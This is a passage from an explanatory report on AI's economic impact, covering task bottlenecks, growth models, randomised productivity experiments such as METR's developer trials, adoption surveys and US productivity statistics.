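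The economists also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future and ran their answers through the model. The median result was 8.6% more GDP, close to the substantial scenario, and half of the results fell between 3% and 19%. The survey is a useful record of what people expect, but the public has no special knowledge of AI in 2030, so the match is not evidence that the scenario is right.

### Bottleneck tasks

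Once AI does some tasks almost for free, the tasks it can't do start to limit output. How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, a task that becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others is used only about 5% more relative to them. Economists call tasks poor substitutes when the elasticity between them is below 1.

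Imagine a guidebook publisher with ten employees. Three translate, and seven research, edit and sell. The publisher has some freedom in the mix, because selling a guide in more languages partly makes up for having fewer guides. If the elasticity is 0.5, the arithmetic is simple: one divided by output equals the weighted average of one divided by the amount of each task. With every amount set to 1 at the start,

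1 / output = 0.3/1 + 0.7/1 = 1

Now AI translates anything into any language at no cost. The amount of translation becomes unlimited, its term shrinks to zero, and 0.7 remains. Output rises to 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.43 times its old level, although the publisher can have as much translation as it likes. In this case the three translators have left or sit idle. If they learn the other jobs instead, ten people do the work that seven did, and the amount of each remaining task rises to 10/7 = 1.43:

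1 / output = 0.7/1.43 = 0.49

Once the translators move to other work, output is 1/(1 − 0.3)² = 2.04 times its old level. Their move raises output by the same proportion as the free translation did, so a country where displaced workers stay unemployed loses a large part of what AI could bring.

The tax office in the earlier example could not change its mix of forms, because every client needs every form, so its elasticity of substitution is zero. The table shows how much the assumed elasticity matters when AI makes 30% of the work free.

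| Elasticity between tasks | Output if the workers stay put | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 1.43 times |
| 0.3 | 1.17 times | 1.66 times |
| 0.5 | 1.43 times | 2.04 times |
| 0.75 | 2.92 times | 4.16 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of the five people behind the Anthropic scenarios, focuses on bottlenecks in his work on AI, and calls them weak links. The idea goes back to a model by Michael Kremer named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

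Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the "stay put" formula to the American economy. Software makes up about 2% of GDP. If AI made all of it free and unlimited, GDP would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3, the value they prefer. If AI instead did half the work that people do now, which is a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by 18% at an elasticity of 0.3. Anthropic's extreme scenario gives a larger rise of 32%, even though its AI is far from infinitely productive, because its model uses a higher elasticity, 0.5, and lets displaced workers change occupation and investors build more machines, while the simpler formula holds everything else fixed.

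The result is very sensitive to the elasticity. Jones also estimates that replacing half of the economy's inputs with AI would raise GDP by 19%, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on Conversable Economist, the blog of the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article. That matches an elasticity of 0.2 in the formula above. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same change would double GDP.

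The case for a low elasticity rests partly on computers. Jones notes that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing by about 2% a year. The share of private business income that goes to computers peaked at about 4.3% in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it as it got cheaper that this share would have risen. Jones and Tonetti add that most studies put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, and that the elasticity for single tasks must be lower still, because the capital-labour figure also includes firms' ability to automate more tasks.

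This is good evidence about computers but weaker evidence about AI. A computer in 1990 could do a fixed range of tasks, and the rest stayed out of its reach for a long time. Jones's critics expect AI to take over the remaining tasks as well. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects automation to arrive much earlier than he does, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two sides disagree so much because economists regard bottlenecks as a serious limit and AI researchers largely do not. Both sides can accept the table above, because their dispute is about how many tasks will still need people in 2040, which estimates of past elasticities cannot settle.

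### Does AI create a new bottleneck?

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, thinks AI adds a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided (*AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, 2026). Computers made calculation and finding information faster, and people could use the results straight away. A spreadsheet with bad inputs gives bad answers, but its arithmetic is still correct, and a page found online is the same as the library copy. Generative AI produces finished work, such as a legal brief or a program, that can be wrong in ways that look convincing. Somebody has to check the work, and checking takes the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this extra work the verification tax.

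Frey gives the example of Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm that in April 2026 had to answer for a court filing full of invented citations and other AI errors. The firm's own review missed the mistakes, and the opposing lawyers found them. He also warns that if firms hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI writes the first drafts, they will later have fewer experts who can check those drafts.

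Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on a motion, six of them on the draft. If AI writes the draft instantly and nobody has to check it, the motion takes four hours, and the lawyer can finish two and a half times as many in the same time. If checking takes three hours, the motion takes seven, and the productivity gain falls to 43%. If checking takes six hours, there is no gain. So time spent checking can cancel most of the benefit even when AI writes excellent drafts.

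The best reply starts from an exception that Frey himself makes: AI speeds up work where mistakes do little harm and results are easy to test. That covers more work than it may seem. Programmers can run tests on code, and a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a language such as Lean. AI can also do some of the checking in other fields. For example, it can look up every citation in a brief, which would probably have caught the invented ones at Sullivan & Cromwell. Firms already review the work of junior staff, so only the extra checking reduces the gain from AI. If models make fewer mistakes, firms can check samples instead of everything, as factories do with parts.

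In the computer age, too, saved time went into new work, as in David's example of the business letter. So AI is not the first digital tool with hidden drawbacks, though Frey is right that AI's are of a different kind.

The reply is much weaker for work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one and a person is liable for the result, as in medicine, law and much of management. An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the AI writer. Frey expects courts, insurers and professional bodies to adapt much more slowly than companies release new models, so his bottleneck is likely to slow these fields for years. It isn't a fixed limit, though, and it applies little to programming or mathematics.

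### When growth could feed on itself

Saving time on tasks raises the level of output once. Growth stays faster only if new ideas keep coming, so the boldest forecasts depend on AI doing research.

The argument for explosive growth, meaning growth that keeps getting faster, rests on a feedback loop that Jones and Tonetti call the flywheel. Research produces ideas that improve machines, including AI. Better machines take over more tasks in factories, offices and laboratories, which raises output. A richer economy can then pay for more research.

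Ideas also get harder to find, which slows the flywheel. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that doubling the number of components on a chip at the usual pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Jones and Tonetti use estimates from the same study. In their model, each time the stock of ideas doubles, the economy needs eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

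Whether growth explodes depends on a number they call Φ (phi). It is the percentage by which output eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%. For the American private business sector, the calculation has three steps:

- 1% more research eventually raises the stock of ideas by a third of a percent, because ideas get harder to find.
- 1% more ideas makes people 0.5% more productive at their tasks and machines 4.13% more productive at theirs.
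- The gain from machines counts with a weight of 0.56, which reflects capital's share of income and the extra investment that follows when output grows.

Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + 0.56 × 4.13) ≈ 0.94

With unrounded inputs, Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 0.95. If research spending rises by 10%, output eventually rises by about 9.5%. That pays for 9.5% more research, which raises output by about another 9%. Each round is smaller than the last, so growth does not explode. If Φ were above 1, each round would be larger than the last and growth would speed up without limit. With a Φ of 2, for example, the rounds would be 10%, 20% and 40%.

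Even with a value just below 1, the American economy in the model eventually grows by 19% a year, because a growing population keeps adding researchers and workers. But getting there takes an extremely long time. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is just 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2%.

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry. Φ then rises to about 2. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. In reality, land, energy and raw materials would run short long before then. When Φ is above 1, nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating except tasks that only people can do.

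In this model, long-run growth depends on whether some tasks always need a person. If 3% do, growth eventually slows to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. Machines would by then do everything else almost for free, so the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 3%. If AI takes over every task, growth explodes. In the version based on past business growth, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from growth figures in the 2030s which path the economy was on.

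According to Bazzichi and colleagues, a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues allows explosive growth even with bottlenecks, as long as automation moves through the remaining tasks quickly enough. In Jones and Tonetti's work, growth also takes off once the last weak links are gone, so the disagreement is about whether that takes ten years or a hundred.

Jones and Tonetti's results have changed as they revised their paper. An earlier draft estimated that output would be 19% higher by 2060, compared with 13% in the March 2026 version. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave that February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. In the March version, the share for private business is 87%, meaning that most of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened if firms had improved their machines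 but used them only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950. Jones and Tonetti note on the paper's first page that the numbers may change.

One especially uncertain input is how many tasks firms automated in each decade since 1950. To measure it, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over, which they call their "heroic measurement". On those estimates, machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. When they assume that automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that figure falls to 0.1, which removes almost all of the advantage that drives the flywheel.

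## Controlled experiments: what AI does to people's speed and quality of work

The 27% cost saving in Acemoglu's growth estimate comes from two studies of people at work. Randomised experiments are the most reliable source for such numbers. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare the speed and quality of their work. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck is an effect of AI. Ordinary company data is harder to interpret, because productive people may be quicker to take up AI.

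### The first results

The early studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their numbers don't describe current ones. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, paid 453 professionals, such as marketers, consultants and managers, to write two short work documents, for example a press release or a delicate email. Everyone wrote the first without AI, and a randomly chosen half got ChatGPT for the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used it. With ChatGPT, writing time fell by 40% and grades rose by 18%, and people who had done badly on the first document gained most. But the documents took only 20 to 30 minutes and needed no knowledge of a particular firm. Most users also handed in ChatGPT's text with little editing, so the experiment measured ChatGPT's writing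 about as much as people's work with it.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI tool to suggest replies during customer chats. Agents got the tool at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, because managers chose the order. Agents with the tool solved about 15% more problems an hour (14% in the 2023 draft that Acemoglu used). New and less skilled agents improved by about a third, while the best agents got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool, probably because the tool passed on the best agents' habits.

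In a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI greatly improved performance on one set of tasks and greatly worsened it on another task. The researchers randomly gave some consultants GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and gave the rest no AI. On 18 small tasks about inventing and launching a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and got grades about 40% higher. The researchers also designed a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. Consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, and the interview notes contained a clue that changed what the sales figures seemed to mean. Of the consultants without AI, 84% found the right answer, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the uneven boundary of AI's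 abilities a "jagged frontier", since two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for losses of this kind. In its model, output depends on a person's effort plus the combined contribution of skill and AI. People prefer to avoid effort, so they make less of it when AI gets better. This does little harm while the AI works, but when it fails, they have already put in too little effort to make up for it. Under some conditions, a tool that is more capable but fails just as often therefore lowers average output. This is only a proof that such losses can happen, but it fits the consultants' case well, since GPT-4 gave them a confident answer and a reason to read the notes less carefully.

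### Experienced programmers

Many later experiments are about programming. In 2023 Sida Peng and colleagues had 95 freelance programmers write a basic web server, and those with an AI tool that suggests code needed 56% less time. Becker, Rush and colleagues object in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) that this task is unlike most programming and that the model's training data probably included many similar servers. Studies inside companies found 14% to 51% more output, but they measured output by counting lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (pieces of code that a programmer submits to a project for review). AI can inflate all of these counts by writing longer code or by splitting one job into several.

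Becker and colleagues at METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, designed their trial to avoid both problems. They recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's models of early 2025. The developers recorded how long each job took, including the corrections that reviewers asked for.

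The developers completed 246 jobs, which averaged two hours. The jobs done with AI took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting an average cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists an average cut of 38%.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. Their screens were idle more of the time. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote. They also knew their projects so well that AI gave them little new information, and it often lacked the unwritten knowledge they took for granted.

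The error about speed is odd because the developers' forecasts of how long each job would take tracked the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. But a developer who finishes a job with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for speed. The same mistake could affect every survey that asks workers how much time AI saves them.

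People can also be right about speed and still overstate the benefit. In a survey it described in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what a worker's team or managers would find useful). Suppose a developer uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes that would have taken five hours by hand. That is 30 times faster, but if nobody would have spent five hours on the chart, AI did not save most of those hours.

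The slowdown was measured in a small sample, and the confidence interval (the range of true effects that fits the data reasonably well) runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the true slowdown could be close to zero. The result also covers only experts working on large, old projects with AI from early 2025. Becker and colleagues expected that results could well differ for beginners, new projects or later models.

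### The follow-up and its missing participants

METR began testing newer tools in August 2025, when many programmers had started using AI agents. It again assigned each job by coin flip, this time with more than 800 jobs and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time per job with AI | Confidence interval |
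|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, the 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals for the follow-up include zero, so the data alone don't show that AI saved any time. METR thinks it probably did, because the follow-up lost the people and the jobs that AI helps most. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some jobs because they didn't want to do them without AI.

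The effect on the estimate can be large. For example, a developer might have ten jobs of equal length, with AI cutting the time by 10% on six of them and by 60% on the other four, an average saving of 30%. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial because the coin toss might require doing them without AI, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept random assignment. Some developers left jobs unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it unclear how many hours each job took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. A speedup is plausible, since most of the known biases hide gains, but the follow-up doesn't show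 whether AI saves a fifth of the time or half of it.

### Comparing one model with another

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) presents a design that avoids some of these difficulties. The study randomly assigns each participant an AI model, so nobody has to work without AI. Everyone does the same task, so nobody can keep the jobs AI does best out of the study.

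In the pilot, participants used either Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing language model to a new use. Their result was the program's speed at the end. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4).

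That is a large gain from a newer model, and it comes on top of whatever help Opus 4.6 already gave. But the study tried out a method on a single task, and METR released it as a research note, which gets less review than its full papers. Making a program run faster also suits AI especially well, because an agent can try a change, measure the result and try again. The newer model might help much less with a task such as choosing which research question to pursue, where results are harder to measure. The pilot also doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

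### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the experiments tested different kinds of work. AI helped most with short, self-contained tasks such as writing a press release, and least where the answer depended on context the model lacked, as in a ten-year-old software project. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled more than 100 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were larger when people had to make a decision than when they had to create something.

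The user's skill also affects how much AI helps. Beginners gained most in the writing and customer-support studies, where the AI's suggestions were usually good enough to use unchanged, so weaker workers caught up by accepting them. But stronger users can gain more when they have to pick out the good parts. Aouad and colleagues cite a university debating competition in which the better students benefited more because they made better use of the AI's information.

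*Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 673 apprentices in Germany, all in their final year of training for IT jobs at twelve vocational schools. Randomly chosen apprentices got access to AI for typical tasks of their trade. Gains tended to be largest on the tasks that apprentices without AI did worst, but apprentices who understood AI better generally gained more than the rest.

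Newer models almost certainly also explain part of the difference, though the METR trials can't separate their effect from that of other changes. Between the slowdown of early 2025 and the apparent gain among the same ten developers later that year, the tools, the pay, the jobs and the developers' experience with AI all changed. The November pilot isolates the effect of the model because everything else was the same for both groups.

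The studies also differ in when they counted work as finished. Peng and colleagues stopped timing when the web server passed its automatic tests. Becker and colleagues kept timing until another developer had reviewed the code and the original developer had made the corrections. In early tests on some of the projects from Becker's study, AI agents often got the main part of a job right but left out documentation or tests that the projects required. That work might have counted as finished in Peng's study but not in Becker's.

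Unfinished work can create extra work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks the work of software teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but the time spent on reviews and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster than those gains. Nobody randomised these teams, and a busy team may have more bugs for other reasons. Still, an experiment that timed only the code's author would have missed the extra work for reviewers.

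### From a faster task to a more productive worker

An experiment usually measures the saving on one task, while an employer cares about the whole week. Suppose AI cuts the time for writing reports by 30%, and an analyst spends a quarter of a 40-hour week on them. The reports now take 7 hours instead of 10, so the analyst does the old week's work in 37 hours. If the free hours go into more of the same mix of work, output rises by

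40 ÷ 37 − 1 = 8.1%

A 30% saving can bring no more than that if the mix of work stays fixed. If colleagues need an extra hour to check the reports, the team saves only two hours and the gain falls to 5.3% (40 ÷ 38). If the analyst spends the three hours on unimportant emails, there is no gain.

The analyst could also change the mix and write more reports, since they are now cheaper to produce. In July 2026 METR (2026) published a formula for this situation, which it uses for AI researchers:

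U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the worker's new output divided by the old, β is the share of time that the task took before AI, and g is how many times faster the task is with AI. σ is the elasticity of substitution between this task and the others, as in the model of the guidebook publisher. For the analyst, β is 0.25 and g is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. With an elasticity of zero, the formula gives the same 8.1% gain as the simple sum. The table adds a case where AI cuts the time spent on reports by 90%.

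| Elasticity between reports and other work | Gain if AI saves 30% | Gain if AI saves 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 45% |
| 1 | 9% | 78% |
| 2 | 11% | 225% |

When AI saves 30% of the time on a task, the worker gains about a tenth overall and the elasticity hardly matters, but when it saves 90%, the gain depends heavily on the elasticity. So as models get better, an accurate measurement of the time saved on one task becomes a poorer guide to the worker's overall gain. Such savings are also only one input to an estimate of national growth.

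### What a trial of one task leaves out

Most trials give people a new tool without changing their job, team or firm, so the results leave out gains like those factories got by rearranging their floors around electric motors.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) comes closer to testing a new way of organising work. The researchers asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it. Companies might therefore be able to staff some projects with one person instead of two, but the exercise lasted only a day, so it can't show whether that person would still do well after a year without a colleague to learn from.

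Short trials can also easily miss effects on learning. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin in which programmers learned to use an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Those with AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test of what they had learned. Programmers who asked the AI to explain ideas, or who adapted its code themselves, kept their skills better than those who let it do the work.

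Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, found a similar pattern among 573 consultants. They gave a random group access to ChatGPT, with training, for three data-science tasks outside the consultants' own skills. This group scored higher than the others on all three, though not as high as professional data scientists. When the consultants later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the ChatGPT group showed no sign of having learned more than the rest.

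This may matter little to a firm that always has the tool, and new abilities are valuable even if they depend on it. On tasks beyond their formal training, the apprentices in Brosch and colleagues' trial did 26 to 31 percentage points better with AI. They also understood what they had done about as well as those without AI, at least right afterwards. If apprentices can do work that used to require a specialist, firms may offer services they could not afford before. A trial can show that such work has become possible, but not whether anyone will pay for it.

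Early evidence from software suggests that much of the extra work may find few users. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, tracked what developers produced after they started using AI coding tools, from the code they saved to the programs they released. It found more new applications in software marketplaces, but no matching rise in people's total use of applications.

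## Business surveys and national statistics: what has changed in the economy so far

Experiments measure AI's effect on individual tasks, while surveys and national accounts cover whole firms and industries, where gains have so far been hard to find. By late 2026 about half of American employees had used AI at work, but most of them only occasionally. American productivity has grown faster since 2023 than in the decade before the pandemic, and economists disagree about whether AI contributed.

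### Who uses AI

*Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes a Stanford University figure that 78% of businesses had adopted AI in 2024. The US Census Bureau's figure stayed below 10% that year. The figures differ because the two surveys covered different firms and defined AI use differently.

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, so any one business answers every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The survey asks whether the business used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes, and by late 2025 about 10% did, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from AI used to produce goods and services to AI used in any business function, which would include bookkeeping or marketing. The share jumped to about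 18%. Joining the two series would therefore show a sudden boom that comes mostly from the new wording. On the new question, the share had reached 25% by the start of December 2026, according to *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

Each business counts once in this figure, whatever its size, and most businesses are small. If a town has nine shops with ten staff each and a hospital with 410, and only the hospital uses AI, then 10% of employers use AI but they account for 82% of the jobs. Larger firms are also more likely to use AI. Willison found that in October 2026, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used it, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

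Surveys of workers give higher numbers. In one, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis with the economist Alex Bick, the share of American workers who used generative AI in their jobs rose from 31% in November 2024 to 41% in November 2025, according to an Economist article republished by Mint. Only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. Gallup (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily.

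Executives report the highest rates of AI use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of their firms were actively using AI.

| Who answers | What counts as use | Share | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| American businesses (Census Bureau) | any business function in the last two weeks | 25% | late 2026 |
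| American workers (St Louis Fed) | generative AI at work | 41% | November 2025 |
| American employees (Gallup) | at work, at least a few times a year | 53% | third quarter of 2026 |
| American employees (Gallup) | at work, every day | 16% | third quarter of 2026 |
| Executives in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | the firm actively uses AI | 69% | around the end of 2025 |

Daily use of AI affects national output far more than use a few times a year, and so far only about one worker in six uses it daily.

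### How much they use it

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives between November 2025 and January 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. More than 90% of the firms reported that AI had not affected employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, according to People Matters.

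The small effects are consistent with such light use. An executive who does two hours' work in those 1.5 hours saves half an hour, or about 1% of a 40-hour week, which is too little to notice in a company's accounts. The answers also cover the previous three years, and hardly any firm used generative AI in the first of those. They are impressions, too, and the programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI had not transformed many firms by early 2026, but it can't distinguish a gain of 1% from no gain.

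The same executives expected that over the next three years AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. The productivity gain is a little under half a percentage point a year, which is several times Acemoglu's estimate but still modest. Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

A separate survey of American executives found more benefit. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. Executives reported productivity gains, but the measured gains were smaller than the ones they perceived. Most of the gains seemed to come from new products and higher demand, with less from lower costs. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

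The St Louis Fed's researchers estimated that the share of all work hours in which people used generative AI also rose, from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025.

Use has since deepened at some firms. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations. The amount of text it wrote for customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that were already customers in June 2025 it grew fourfold, so about half of the increase came from existing customers using it more. More text doesn't necessarily mean more useful work, and the data cover only OpenAI's own customers, which tend to be larger companies that spend more on research. OpenAI also employs or pays all of the researchers.

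### Five figures for one year

Published estimates of American productivity growth in 2025 range from 0.2% to 2.8%, and each is defensible.

| Estimate | Source | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | Bureau of Labor Statistics | output per hour in businesses outside farming, fourth quarter of 2025 against fourth quarter of 2024 |
| 2.7% | Erik Brynjolfsson | output per hour, from revised job figures and strong growth late in the year |
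| 2.2% | Bureau of Labor Statistics | the same output per hour, average of 2025 against average of 2024 |
| 1.9% | The Economist | GDP growth against growth in total hours worked |
| 0.2% | Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco | productivity after removing the effect of working people and machines harder |

The official figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in March. They leave out government, non-profit institutions and households, where output is hard to measure. The Bureau's two figures differ only in that one compares fourth quarters and the other compares annual averages. If output per hour stood at 100 throughout one year and then rose to 101, 102, 103 and 104 in the quarters of the next, the gain would be 4% between fourth quarters but only 2.5% between annual averages. In 2025 most of the growth came after the spring, so the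 fourth-quarter comparison gives the higher number.

Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who studied the customer-support agents, pointed to a correction that cut about 403,000 jobs from the official count while output held up, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He also cited fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7%, but the government's first estimate was 1.4%, partly because of a federal shutdown. Brynjolfsson has a commercial interest in the question because he co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses adopt AI.

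The Economist made its estimate before the official figure came out, using GDP growth of 2.2% in 2025 and allowing for a small rise in hours worked. GDP includes government output, so the shutdown lowered this estimate but did not directly lower the Bureau's.

Frey cites the San Francisco Fed's figure as labour productivity, but the series he links to measures total factor productivity, which leaves out the gain from extra equipment. The bank also tries to leave out the gain from working people and machines harder. A baker whose ovens used to stand half empty can bake more loaves an hour when orders pick up, without any better method. Nobody observes directly how hard firms work their people and machines, so the bank has to estimate it, and the quarterly results jump around. In a year of heavy spending on equipment, the bank's figure can be close to zero even if output per hour grows by 2.2%.

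Revisions to the data add to the uncertainty. In March the Bureau put productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 2.8%. By May, when Frey wrote, the official rate was 1.8%. That revision of one percentage point is larger than a forecast AI contribution of half a point a year.

### When the pickup began

US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' November release, reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The August edition of the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first reported second-quarter growth at an annual rate of 1.4%, which the Bureau later raised to 2.1%. Year-on-year growth is steadier and has hardly changed in 2026.

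Output per hour in the United States has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. The recent rate equals the average since 1947, so growth has returned to its usual pace after a weak decade. This is welcome, but it does not look like a new industrial revolution.

The timing also counts against AI as the main cause, because ChatGPT was one month old when productivity growth picked up at the beginning of 2023. Productivity fell by 1.5% in 2022, then grew by 2.0% in 2023, 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. Batten calculates in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that growth averaged 2.7% a year from the start of the pickup to the third quarter of 2025. Growth was fastest in 2024, when people used generative AI in about 4% of work hours. Use has spread a great deal since then, but growth has slowed.

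In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists at the Federal Reserve Board, also judge that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. But they think AI has all the features of a general-purpose technology and will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity later. They base this second judgement on how fast the models are improving and how widely people are adopting them, so weak early statistics did not change it.

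A rough sum shows what AI could have contributed. Between late 2024 and mid-2025 the share of work hours that involved generative AI rose by 1.6 points. If AI makes those hours 15% to 30% more productive, the range that one review of workplace studies reports, output per hour rises by

1.6 × 0.15 = 0.24 points, up to 1.6 × 0.30 = 0.48 points

The Economist published nearly the same range, 0.25 to 0.5 points, and called it almost certainly too high, because workers don't turn all the time they save into useful output. The range is still far above zero. If use keeps deepening, a contribution of that size each year would be clear within a decade, even though it is easy to miss in a single year.

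Some economists already see AI's effect in national productivity figures. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first wrote that the gains found in experiments had not reached those figures, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after productivity was revised sharply upward. The revision came from a lower count of hours worked, and hours can fall for many reasons. Stricter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. If nine workers each produce $60 an hour and a tenth worker produces $20, the average is $56. When the tenth worker leaves, the average rises by 7% although nobody works any better. Companies also grew cautious about hiring while American tariffs were uncertain.

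### The industries that save the most time

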